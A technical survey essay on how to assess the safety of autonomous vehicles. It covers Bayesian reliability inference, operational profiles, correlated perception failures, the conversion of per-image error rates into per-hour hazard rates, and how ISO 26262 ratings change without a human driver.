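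Engineers estimate a profile by dividing the intended use into operating conditions, such as motorway driving in rain, and working out how often each occurs. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, starts with an assumed share for each condition, gives these shares as much weight as 100 miles of driving, then adds the miles that the fleet records in each condition. In his invented example with five conditions, a vehicle has about 2.3 accidents per 1,000 miles if 10% of its driving is in the worst condition and 40% is in the safest. If those two shares are swapped, the same vehicle's rate rises to 3.9.

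A fleet's average profile may not fit any one vehicle in it. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) proposes sharing data across the fleet to learn how dangerous each condition is, then weighting those conditions by how each owner drives. Someone who lives in the mountains would get a different forecast from someone who commutes on a motorway.

The same difficulty arises with language models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, point out that accuracy on a fixed benchmark can differ from reliability in use because users request a different mix of tasks. They weight each type of task by how often users request it. They also calculate results for a set of priors instead of one, which gives a range of failure probabilities.

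Zhao and colleagues examined what happens when a car moves to a city with a different profile. Their car has driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city, just enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers there. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs another 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the first city required. The second city can require more because the assessor began in the first with 90% confidence in the car's very low target rate. For the second city, the assessor has only a comparison with the first, and a 20% doubt about that comparison takes a lot of driving to overcome.

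### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

One response to a changing profile is out-of-distribution testing, which means testing the component with inputs unlike its training data. Lohn tested five image classifiers on 1,000 photographs degraded in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and patches that hid part of the scene, each at ten strengths. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the degradation got stronger. All five classifiers were less accurate on images with many small patches, which resemble falling snow, than on images with one large patch covering about the same area.

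Lohn suggests a new class of SIL for such inputs. Engineers would grade them by how far they are from the training data, set an acceptable failure rate for each grade, and estimate how often each grade occurs in use. The calculation would be the same as for the shuttle in snow. However, this approach covers only the kinds of departure from the training data that somebody thought to test, and engineers can't estimate failure rates as low as one in a million from an accuracy curve measured on 1,000 images.

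Developers could also have the system detect unfamiliar inputs, as SMIRK's second network does, and stop. Lohn considers this useful where a safe fallback exists. A car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a passenger, so it still has to act on unfamiliar inputs, and engineers need to know how well it does so.

### The objection to treating the vehicle as a black box

Popov's main objection to conservative Bayesian inference, as Zhao and colleagues apply it, is that it uses a single failure rate for all miles, so a million miles on quiet motorways count the same as a million in city traffic.

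In his example, the worst of the five conditions initially makes up 10% of the estimated driving profile. Five vehicles then drive a total of 500 miles without an accident, including 127 in the worst condition. The estimated accident rate falls in every condition. But the worst condition now makes up almost 23% of the estimated profile, so the overall forecast rises, by his figures, from about 2.3 to about 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. An assessor who looked only at the 500 accident-free miles would have become more confident.

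The example's numbers favor its argument. The accident rates are thousands of times higher than on real roads, and the initial profile has so little weight that 500 miles can overturn it. The example also assumes that those 500 miles reflect how people will use the vehicles. If test drivers had sought out difficult roads, the miles would be good evidence about those roads but no evidence about the future profile. The objection still holds, because a fleet that expands into harder conditions can become more dangerous on average while still recording no accidents.

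Popov found that conservative Bayesian inference was slightly more optimistic than his own model in this example. With two accidents in the 500 miles, it became so pessimistic that he thought it useless in practice. Defenders of the method can reply that it is guaranteed to be conservative only for the evidence and model it uses, and that the assessor could include the operating conditions. But the assessor would then have to justify a prior belief about each condition, which is harder than justifying one about the whole car.

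### Logs that leave out the type of failure

Missing detail in the records can cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene. The monitor can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should, and some logs record that it made an error but do not record which kind.

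Their assessor is 90% confident that the monitor makes fewer than about 1.1 errors in 10 billion decisions, and believes that neither type of error can be rarer than one in a million billion. Knowing the type of an error doesn't matter as long as the monitor makes none. Then, after about 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor makes one error. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who doesn't know the error's type needs about 10 billion further correct decisions, while one who does needs about 10 trillion. At ten decisions a second, that would take about 32 years of operation in the first case and 32,000 years in the second.

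An assessor who knows the type of each error needs more evidence than one who doesn't, because a monitor can meet its target while making almost all its errors of one type. If it then makes an error of the other type, that error is nearly impossible for a good monitor under the worst prior, and is therefore strong evidence of a bad one. An assessor whose log doesn't record types cannot draw this inference. If the assessor can set a floor only for all errors together, and not for each type, no number of correct decisions will restore the lost confidence.

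For incomplete logs, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor repeat the calculation for every possible combination of error types and keep the lowest result. With two errors, there are three combinations: two needless interventions, two missed interventions, or one of each.

Complete logs would be better but aren't always possible. When the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened without the braking, so analysts have to reconstruct it from recordings or a simulation. The thousandfold gap also depends on the very low floor. Salako and Muhammad chose their figures for illustration and didn't derive them from an ASIL. A real monitor with a well-supported floor for each type of error might show a much smaller gap.

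### When test results depend on one another

The calculations so far treat each demand or mile as independent of the one before. Salako and Zhao drop this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. Suppose a system has a PFD of 0.01, ten times the SIL 3 limit, and is tested on 1,000 demands.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing all 1,000 demands |
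|---|---|
| 1% (independent demands) | 1 in 23,000 |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 89% |

If failures come in long clusters, most tests of this length fall entirely between clusters. A car's detector might work without failure for months and then fail for a week when the winter sun is low.

Even a small doubt about independence can matter. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, the assessor's confidence first rises as failure-free decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a bad system with clustered failures would also produce a long clean record. Salako and Zhao's companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds cases in which a clean record justifies less confidence than one with some failures, presumably because a few isolated failures show that failures don't cluster.

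In other cases, assuming independence does little harm. This is probably true of protection systems that reset after each demand, but less so of a car, which drives in the same weather and traffic for hours at a time.

### Staged deployment

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem for developers of automated cars. Only large-scale use can show that the cars are safe enough, but nobody can justify large-scale use without already having that evidence. In practice, companies start small and expand as long as nothing goes badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this "confidence bootstrapping". According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), they think it is inevitable and have worked out how to limit the risk at each stage.

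Their method asks how likely the fleet is to get through the next stage without a failure, which is a much easier question than what its long-run failure rate is. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a fleet has at most one serious crash in ten billion miles, and the fleet has driven a million miles without one. The formula that Salako and Muhammad published in 2025 gives the lowest probability of a crash-free next stage:

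| Length of the next stage | Probability of no serious crash is at least |
|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 99.6% |
| 1 million miles | 97.4% |
| 10 million miles | 93% |

The 90% prior confidence thus raises the chance of repeating a failure-free record from Littlewood and Strigini's 50% to 97.4%. After ten million failure-free miles, the chance of driving the next million without a failure would be 99.6%, as in the first row, so the company can lengthen the stages as the record grows. If each stage adds a tenth to the total mileage, the fleet needs 59 stages to go from one million miles to 275 million.

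The public bears the risk in each stage, including the 10% chance that the assessor was wrong about the fleet from the start. The probabilities also apply only if the software and the operational profile stay the same, and real expansion usually changes the profile. By early 2026, Waymo had opened its robotaxis to the public in ten American cities and planned to start in London later that year (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). A clean record in Phoenix, where it hardly ever snows and people drive on the right, supports only a limited claim about London.

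### Checking the assessors' beliefs

Researchers could test how well assessors judge safety, even though nobody can directly check a belief that a car causes one death in 9 billion miles. Before each release, assessors would write down a target that later data can confirm, such as a maximum rate of reported crashes, and how confident they are that the system meets it. If they were 90% confident in each of 30 projects, about 27 should meet their targets, and assessors who were right only 70% of the time would probably stand out.

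Operators could test their operational profiles in a similar way. Before entering a new city, a company would forecast its crash rate there from its record in each operating condition and the share of driving it expects in each. A few million miles would be enough to compare the forecast with the actual rate. If forecasts were repeatedly too low, the company would know that it had misjudged the profile or left out a condition that matters. Accurate forecasts of ordinary crashes would make similar reasoning about deaths more believable, although deaths may come from conditions too rare to affect the crash rate.

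## How does an error rate per image become a hazard rate per hour?

Before a car has a crash record, its developers mostly have error rates per image, whereas an integrity level limits dangerous failures per hour. The simplest conversion multiplies the error rate by the number of images per hour, which is 36,000 for a camera that takes ten images a second. If every error counted as a dangerous failure, a function allowed one such failure in 100 million hours could make only one error in 3.6 trillion images.

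Butler and Finelli give the general formula. A program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same probability p. The probability P of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(K × t) ≈ 1 − exp(−K × t × p)

and the failure probability allowed per input is therefore

p = −ln(1 − P) ÷ (K × t)

At ten inputs a second, a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights requires p, the probability of failure per input, to be about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one failure in 360 trillion inputs. The formula assumes that p stays constant during the flight. If it changed, testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage, which would take even more testing.

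SMIRK's pedestrian detector missed 0.18% of close-range images, more than six billion times the 2.8 in ten trillion allowed above. Better training is unlikely to close that gap, but most of it comes from the conversion, because a single missed image rarely endangers anyone.

### Which errors can do harm

For a missed object to become a hazard, the object has to be there, it has to matter to the car's planned path, the error has to last long enough to change what the car does, and nothing else may catch it. A more realistic conversion is

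hazards per hour = dangerous situations per hour × probability of a harmful series of errors in one situation × probability that nothing else catches it

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in 500 hours, and the limit is again one hazard in 100 million hours. The car is then allowed to fail in five of every million encounters. If a separate radar brake catches 99% of the detector's failures, the detector is allowed to fail in one of every 2,000 encounters. This makes the requirement look achievable without any improvement to the detector, but engineers have to justify the encounter rate and the 99%, and decide what counts as a failed encounter.

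Ordinary test scores are little help with that decision. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) points out that these scores count every missed object equally, although some misses could be catastrophic and others are irrelevant. It proposes weighting each object by how much it matters to the driving task. A parked car across the street would then count for less than a stopped car ahead.

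False detections need a different calculation, since they can cause ghost braking when no one is on the road. Their hourly rate depends on how many images the detector processes. SMIRK's detector processes an image only when the radar reports an object on a collision course. If that happened for ten seconds in every hour, the detector would process 100 images an hour instead of 36,000, and the hourly rate of false detections would fall in the same proportion.

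### Errors that last

A tracker is software that follows each object from one image to the next, so that a car stays in the plan if the detector misses it once. Suppose a tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and the detector misses the object in 5% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the object in all nine images of a given sequence is 0.05⁹, or about two in a trillion. If a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9, the probability of nine misses is 0.05 × 0.9⁸, or about 0.02. The average miss rate is the same in both cases, but the probabilities of nine misses differ by a factor of about 11 billion.

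The table shows how often the tracker would lose an object that stayed in view, at ten images a second. The last column uses the formula

losses per hour = 36,000 × 0.05 × (1 − r) × r⁸

where r is the probability that a miss follows a miss.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Probability of missing nine given images | Tracker loses the object about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 2 in a trillion | 15 million hours |
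| 30% | 3 in a million | 12 hours |
| 50% | 2 in 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| 90% | 2 in 100 | 46 seconds |

A test set of unrelated images would give all four detectors the same score. As with Pai's runway signs, only sequences of images show how the misses cluster. The clustering depends on what causes the misses. Random sensor noise may affect one image and not the next, but dark clothing or a low sun will usually affect the next image too.

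*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) builds this persistence into the tracker. Each object has a hidden state, either detectable or undetectable, that tends to carry over from one image to the next. In an example from real traffic, the detector loses a car for three time steps and then finds it again. A tracker that allows for such gaps is more likely to identify it as the same car.

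In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues used a simulator to measure how the length of a gap in detection affects collisions. They had the open-source driving software Apollo follow another car to a red light, and hid that car from the software for periods of varying length. Apollo avoided more collisions as the share of images with a detection rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the longest gap had a much larger effect, and Apollo could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short.

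Short interruptions can still be dangerous in other situations. In another test by Piazzoni and colleagues, a pedestrian crossed the road and the software detected the person in every image, so the miss rate per image was zero. But it often failed to connect one detection with the next and treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the probability of this failure approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it failed to predict the crossing and did not brake. The test was modelled on a fatal accident in 2018, when an experimental automated car hit a pedestrian at night.

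### From image errors to crashes

Engineers therefore have to work out which series of errors is dangerous in each situation. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, turn this into a structured argument that connects a detector's test results to the car's crash rate:

1. Engineers list the situations in which a perception error could cause a crash, such as approaching a stopped car.
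2. For each situation, they use physics and simulation to find the misperception patterns, or series of errors, that would make the car behave dangerously.
3. They multiply how often the situation occurs by the probability of a dangerous pattern in it, and by the probability that the pattern leads to a crash.
4. To estimate the pattern's probability, they divide the situation by conditions that affect only perception, such as fog or crowding.
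5. In each condition, a formula links the pattern's probability to the error rate for single images.
6. They add up the results for all situations and include an allowance for situations that nobody listed.

To set the allowance, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% would be the unlisted part. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, which may not be true.

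Their worked example is a car that drives at up to 40 km/h and approaches a stopped car. It uses PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, at ten images a second. In the worst case, the car crashes if it stops braking for 0.48 seconds, which is five images. The tracker loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash takes at least 14 misses. An approach lasts at most 55 images. If p is the miss probability per image and the misses are independent, then

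probability of a dangerous pattern ≤ the sum, for i from 14 to 55, of C(55, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ⁱ

where C(55, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 55. Salay and colleagues took p from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings from the area around Karlsruhe, and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Images tested | 1,479 | 67 |
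| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 images | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Together, these figures give a dangerous pattern in about one approach out of 10,000. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres and that every dangerous pattern ends in a crash. They calculate at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per image, which could be mistaken for a SIL 2 failure rate if it were read as crashes per hour. At 36,000 images an hour, this upper bound equals one crash in about 125 hours, nearly 800 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows.

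Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the result because the detector's miss rate in them was measured on only 67 images, which leaves a wide margin of error. The measured rate was slightly lower than in other scenes. If the same detector had the same measured rate on 1,479 crowded images, the bound would fall almost ninefold, to one crash in about 1,100 hours.

The bound is cautious in two respects. It counts any 14 misses, even scattered ones that would not make the tracker lose the car, and it assumes a stopped car every 500 metres, which few roads have. However, the independence assumption can make the bound too low. Salay and colleagues accept that the assumption suits typical cars but not unusual ones, which the detector may miss in every image. If the detector never recognised one stopped car in 1,000, the average miss rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the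 car using the detector would crash about once every 12 hours. Salay and colleagues propose a separate formula for unusual cars, but someone must identify those cars before it can be used.

A later study shows how much the persistence step contributes. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reused the stopped-car argument for a camera detector. They described the same tracker, but their calculation treated every missed image as a crash. With an upper bound of 23% on the miss rate, they obtained 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per image, or about 18 an hour. Their miss rate was a few times higher than the one Salay and colleagues used, but their crash rate was about 2,300 times higher, mostly because their calculation left out the tracker. They correctly call their assumption conservative, but a bound of 18 crashes an hour is too loose to be useful.

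### The Intel and Mobileye model

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), who work for Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye, connect perception errors to collisions with a simpler model in *MTBF Model for AVs*. The title refers to the mean time between failures, where a failure is a collision. The equation is

λ = λ₁ × p₁ + λ₂ × p₂

Here λ is the number of collisions per hour, λ₁ is the rate of errors that make a scene look more dangerous than it is, such as false alarms, and λ₂ is the rate of errors that make it look safer, such as missed objects. Each p is the share of driving time in which an error of that type would cause a collision. Only errors that change the car's safety decision count, so a false alarm in the next lane may not matter. Engineers can divide the calculation further by speed and road type.

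Oboril and colleagues took the shares of time for motorways from drone recordings of German traffic. They considered only failures to detect a vehicle ahead and collisions likely to injure someone seriously. They left out false alarms because a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h would cause such a collision only if the vehicle behind was less than 20 metres away.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
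|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100 to 130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130 to 180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

The weighted average is 19.9%. (The paper also prints 0.176 for this figure, but that is the value for the middle speed range.) A car that should have one serious collision in a million hours may therefore have at most

10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.199 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour

or one in 200,000 hours. By the paper's own estimate, human drivers on German motorways have a serious accident about once in 130,000 hours.

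Oboril and colleagues state that a million hours between failures requires a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵. Their introduction gives this figure without a unit, but their detailed results give it in errors per hour. It is also rounded, since exactly 10⁻⁵ errors per hour would lead to a collision about every 500,000 hours. At ten images a second, someone who read the figure as a rate per image would accept 0.36 severe errors an hour and a serious collision every 14 hours. The correct limit at that frame rate is about 1.4 severe errors in ten billion images.

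The traffic data thus relax the naive limit by a factor of only five, because a car on a busy motorway is often close behind another. Any further relaxation has to come from how a severe miss is defined, and in the paper's example the result depends heavily on how misses are counted. In 1.4 hours of recordings, PointPillars made three severe misses that lasted 17 images in total. Oboril and colleagues counted every image as a new error, which gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper misprints this as per second) and a serious collision about every 25 minutes. Counting three errors instead would give a serious collision about every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that the model ignores how long errors last and plan to add this. They also expect a commercial system with several sensors to do much better than this academic detector.

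The equation multiplies the two factors because it treats errors and dangerous situations as independent, but heavy rain could make both more common. On the motorway, the collision rate would be at most five times higher, even if every severe miss happened in a dangerous situation. The underestimate can be much larger for rare situations. If a pedestrian steps out once in 500 hours and is in danger for three seconds, the situation takes up one part in 600,000 of the driving time. If the detector failed only in those seconds, the equation would underestimate the collision rate by a factor of 600,000. Some dependence is likely here, because the pedestrians SMIRK missed at close range all seem to have been partly out of view, as pedestrians often are when they step into the road.

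### Which error rate to use

Converting an error rate per image into a hazard rate per hour requires the error rate in the dangerous situation, not the average over a test set. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) estimates a separate rate for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn. It updates each rate by Bayesian inference from a weak prior, then weights the rates by how often each situation occurs. When the situation is uncertain, it divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probability, so a failure when rain is 80% likely counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

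They tested the method on a camera detector, using a public collection of American driving images. Overall, the detector found 65% of the people in the images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure looks very precise because it is based on almost 25,000 people, but only 22 of them appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. That is so few that the true share found in those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Engineers who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to collect more data or keep the car off the road in such fog.

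CUBICS covers only part of the conversion. It counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as one just ahead. It also assumes that outcomes within a situation are independent, although Herd and colleagues accept that failures may cluster, for instance around dark clothing at night. The number of situations grows quickly, since ten conditions with three values each would give 59,049 combinations, most with hardly any data. The method also cannot flag a situation that nobody defined.

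Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether an error limit met in one condition also holds in another for lidar detection of cars. Their detector combines four PointPillars networks and rejects a detection when the networks' outputs differ too much or their uncertainty is too high. They set the rejection threshold so that, on average, wrong detections made up no more than a fixed share of accepted detections. Then they applied the same threshold at a different distance, in different weather, or to another dataset with its own trained detector.

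When each image was treated as independent, some limits did not hold on different data. A threshold chosen on one dataset to meet a 1% limit clearly failed to meet it on the other in all five random divisions of the data. With a looser limit of 10%, thresholds chosen at short range or in clear weather often failed at long range or in rain. At one threshold, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17% in rain, even though a standard score for separating right from wrong detections improved slightly. That score does not account for wrong detections being more common in rain.

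Thresholds that still met the 1% limit in the new condition also rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. A detector that reports almost nothing makes few false reports, but it misses most of the traffic. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second limit, on missed objects.

Images from the same recording are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted each recording as one observation, only 5 of 240 comparisons gave a clear answer, compared with 168 when they counted images. Showing that a 1% limit holds takes at least 299 independent recordings to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it, with no wrong detection in any of them. The two validation sets contained 150 and 45 recordings, so neither could confirm even the 1% limit, which is far looser than any limit a high integrity level would imply.

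### What data would settle a conversion

Engineers who wanted to justify a conversion would have to record whole encounters, with these details:

- How often each dangerous situation occurs per hour of driving in the intended area. Oboril and colleagues warn that recordings of human drivers may not fit an automated car, which might keep a different distance.
- A label for every image in the encounter, so that engineers can measure how long misses last as well as how common they are.
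- The distance, speed and path of each missed object. Engineers can then run the driving software on the same series of misses and see whether it would have braked too late.
- The weather, light and traffic during both errors and dangerous situations, to check whether the two tend to coincide.
- What the other sensors and monitors reported at the same moments, since they may fail on the same objects.

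A backup system can reduce the number of test encounters that engineers need. Suppose the safety target allows the car to hit one in 10,000 of the pedestrians who step in front of it, and the backup prevents nine out of ten collisions when the detector fails. The detector can then fail in one encounter out of 1,000 and still meet the target, so engineers need 3,000 test encounters without a failure instead of 30,000.

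A test without failures provides no evidence about the backup system, because that system never had to act. Engineers would have to remove detections on purpose and see whether the backup still stops the car. Salay and colleagues suggest a similar simulation, with randomly inserted errors, to find out how many dangerous patterns end in a crash.

Some steps of the conversion can be checked within days. For the detector that misses 5% of images, if the misses were independent, the tracker would lose an object in view once in 15 million hours. If a test car's tracker lost even one this way in the first week, the independence assumption would almost certainly be wrong, and engineers could use the lengths of the recorded gaps to replace it.

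## Do severity, exposure and controllability ratings work without a human driver?

In a conventional car, many component failures never become accidents because the driver corrects them. ISO 26262 accounts for this through the controllability rating, so removing the driver can raise an ASIL even if the rest of the car stays the same.

Suppose a lane-keeping system stops steering on a motorway. The car could hit another vehicle at speed (S3), and motorway driving is common (E4). If an attentive driver can easily steer back, controllability is C1, the digits add up to 8, and the function needs ASIL B. With nobody to steer, controllability becomes C3, the sum is 10, and the function needs ASIL D, which carries the standard's strictest requirements.

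Changing the controllability rating from C1 to C3 affects most of the ASIL table. The number of severity and exposure combinations that need an ASIL rises from three to nine, out of 12.

### Who can act at each level of automation

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0, where the human does all the driving, to 5.

| Level | What the car does | Who could correct a failure |
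|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | A driver who is doing the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed under supervision | A driver who should be watching, but may not be |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions and asks the driver to take over when necessary | A driver who needs time to take over |
| 4 | Drives itself in some conditions without needing a driver | Other road users, and sometimes a passenger |
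| 5 | Drives itself in all conditions | Other road users, and sometimes a passenger |

Some controllability can remain at Levels 4 and 5. Putze and colleagues note that the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 defines controllability by the reactions of "the persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle. If a driverless taxi brakes for no reason, the driver behind may still stop in time. Schildbach still expects a C3 rating in general from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be blind, disabled or untrained.

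In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) rated the same function, continuously steering a car along its lane, at every automation level from 1 to 5. They divided Level 2 into two cases because people who only supervise a machine tend to lose attention.

| Hazard | Level 1, or Level 2 with an attentive driver | Level 2 with an inattentive driver, or Levels 3 to 5 |
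|---|---|---|
| System steers too little and the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| System steers too much and the car leaves its lane | D | D |
| System switches off without warning | B | D |
| Control passes badly between driver and system | B | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take over) |
| System obstructs other vehicle systems | B | D |

Four of the five hazards rise from ASIL B to ASIL D. The fifth, excessive steering, needs ASIL D even with an attentive driver, presumably because the study assumed no limit on how hard the system could steer. Both cars are Level 2 and could have identical hardware and software, so the rating depends on a prediction about how people will behave.

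However, the ASIL D ratings depend on the assumption that no other system in the car would catch the failure. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability at Levels 4 and 5, and they assigned C3 to every case without an attentive driver. A manufacturer with an independent backup might be able to justify a lower rating.

### Takeover time

At Level 3, controllability depends mainly on how quickly the driver can take over. Brewer and colleagues cite a study in which disengaged drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning sound or vibration, but the cars still strayed up to about a metre out of their lane. Other studies suggest drivers need around ten seconds to refocus on the road. In simulators, less than an hour of automated driving made drivers 0.8 to 1.5 seconds slower to brake.

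A car is travelling at 130 km/h around a bend with a radius of one kilometre, with 85 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. If it stops steering and goes straight, it crosses the lane marking after about 1.1 seconds. A driver who starts steering after 0.7 seconds has little time to correct the path. In ten seconds, the car travels about 360 metres.

Designers can give the driver more time by letting the system run on backup parts for a fixed period after a fault. If that period is longer than the takeover time, a rating of C2 or even C1 may be reasonable. But that rating then depends on the backup parts having enough integrity to keep the car in its lane until the driver is ready.

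Brewer and colleagues point out that a car's attention monitor would need a safety assessment of its own. If the monitor is the reason for a C1 rating, its failure could leave an inattentive driver in charge of a system developed only to ASIL B. American trains have a similar device called an alerter, which applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond to a prompt, typically within 30 seconds. Alerters have greatly reduced accidents caused by sleeping drivers, but some drivers can reset them while half asleep.

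### Parts built for a car with a driver

An automated car's steering and brakes are usually derived from those of conventional cars. Brewer and colleagues also rated these parts, assuming an attentive driver. They rated a sudden loss of power steering ASIL B because the driver can still turn the wheels through the mechanical linkage. In a car without a steering wheel, the electric motor may be the only thing that can turn the wheels, so losing it would mean losing all steering. They rated that loss ASIL D for a steer-by-wire system, which has no mechanical linkage.

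A better-made motor may not be enough to meet both ASIL D goals for power steering in a driverless car. The existing goal is that the system must never steer the car by itself, and a conventional design can meet it by switching off when it detects a fault. That is safe as long as a driver can take over, but in a driverless car it causes a loss of steering, which violates the other goal.

The steering therefore has to keep working after a first fault. Brewer and colleagues describe two solutions. A steer-by-wire system can have enough duplicate parts to tolerate the fault, or the brakes can serve as a backup, since braking one side of the car harder than the other turns it. The original hazard analysis for the brakes may not have covered their use for steering.

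A rating can also depend on another part working. The study gave ASIL B to a brake fault that makes the car turn unexpectedly, because the driver could correct the turn if the steering still worked. Without a driver, the automated system has to detect and correct the turn, so the brake's ASIL B depends on software that didn't exist when engineers assigned it.

Mohan worked with the truck maker Scania, which was adapting existing trucks for automated driving, to develop a method for finding such gaps. In case studies with Scania's senior architects, the method revealed design weaknesses that earlier, less systematic reviews had missed. This suggests that manufacturers cannot carry over the old ratings without reassessing them, even for parts with a long record in conventional vehicles.

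### One component, several kinds of error

A perception component's errors can have very different consequences. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) lists seven ways in which the steering calculation can go wrong. If the calculated force is too low, the car drifts out of its lane, which is rated ASIL B with an attentive driver. If the force acts in the wrong direction, the system steers the car out of its lane, which is rated ASIL D. An intermittent fault can cause either.

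A component inherits the highest level among the safety goals it serves, so the whole calculation needs ASIL D. A limiter on extreme steering commands avoids the ASIL D requirement only while an attentive driver is there to correct gentle drifting.

Without a driver, the rating for a pedestrian missed by SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, rises from ASIL A to ASIL B, or to ASIL C on city streets, where an exposure rating of E3 is more realistic. Ghost braking stays at its illustrative ASIL C because the driver couldn't counteract it anyway. The two hazards therefore have the same level in a driverless city car, so SMIRK's second network, which made missed pedestrians more common, is no longer a clear improvement.

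Engineers can count misses and false detections separately, so they can set a different numerical limit for each. However, they cannot use different development methods for the two errors, because a single training process determines both rates.

### Exposure and severity depend on the car's behaviour

Exposure tables describe how often ordinary drivers encounter a situation. An automated car may encounter it more or less often because it chooses its own route, speed and following distance, within limits set by its makers. Putze and colleagues use the example of sheets of ice falling from a truck. A system that works only in traffic jams, or only behind another vehicle, is much more likely than an ordinary car to have a truck in front of it. Choosing motorways over other roads also changes the exposure.

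A change in exposure can shift the level considerably. Suppose engineers rate driving close behind a truck as E2 for ordinary cars. With S3 and C3, a dangerous failure in that situation is rated ASIL B. If an automated car spends most of its time behind trucks, exposure rises to E4 and the same failure is rated ASIL D. A software update that changes the car's routes could therefore make a component's old rating wrong even if the component itself hasn't changed.

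Becker and colleagues used 48 driving scenarios, each combining speed, road type, whether the driver is manoeuvring, and whether pedestrians are present. The list is manageable for a lane-centring system, but it leaves out following distance and route choice. Adding three following distances and three styles of route planning could raise the number to 432.

A failure can also lead the car into the situation that makes the failure dangerous. If a car misreads a sign and enters a construction site, it is much more likely to meet workers on foot than in normal driving, so an exposure rating based on normal driving would be too low.

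Severity is less of a problem, because a crash at a given speed injures people in much the same way whether or not a human is driving. ISO 26262 suggests S3 when the chance of a critical or unsurvivable injury is above 10%, and S2 when only the chance of a serious injury is above 10%. The standard counts only harm to people, so an empty delivery vehicle that hits a wall with nobody nearby is S0.

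The automated system also chooses the speed. If a car always slows down near pedestrians, engineers might lower the severity rating for a missed pedestrian from S3 to S2. This is justified only if the car slows down even when it has missed the pedestrian, for example because a map marks a school nearby. If the same detector triggers both the slowing and the emergency braking, a car that misses the pedestrian will do neither.

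### Replacing the driver with a fallback

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) proposes rating controllability without a driver by replacing the driver's reaction with two other ratings, transferability and predictability. Three of its six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

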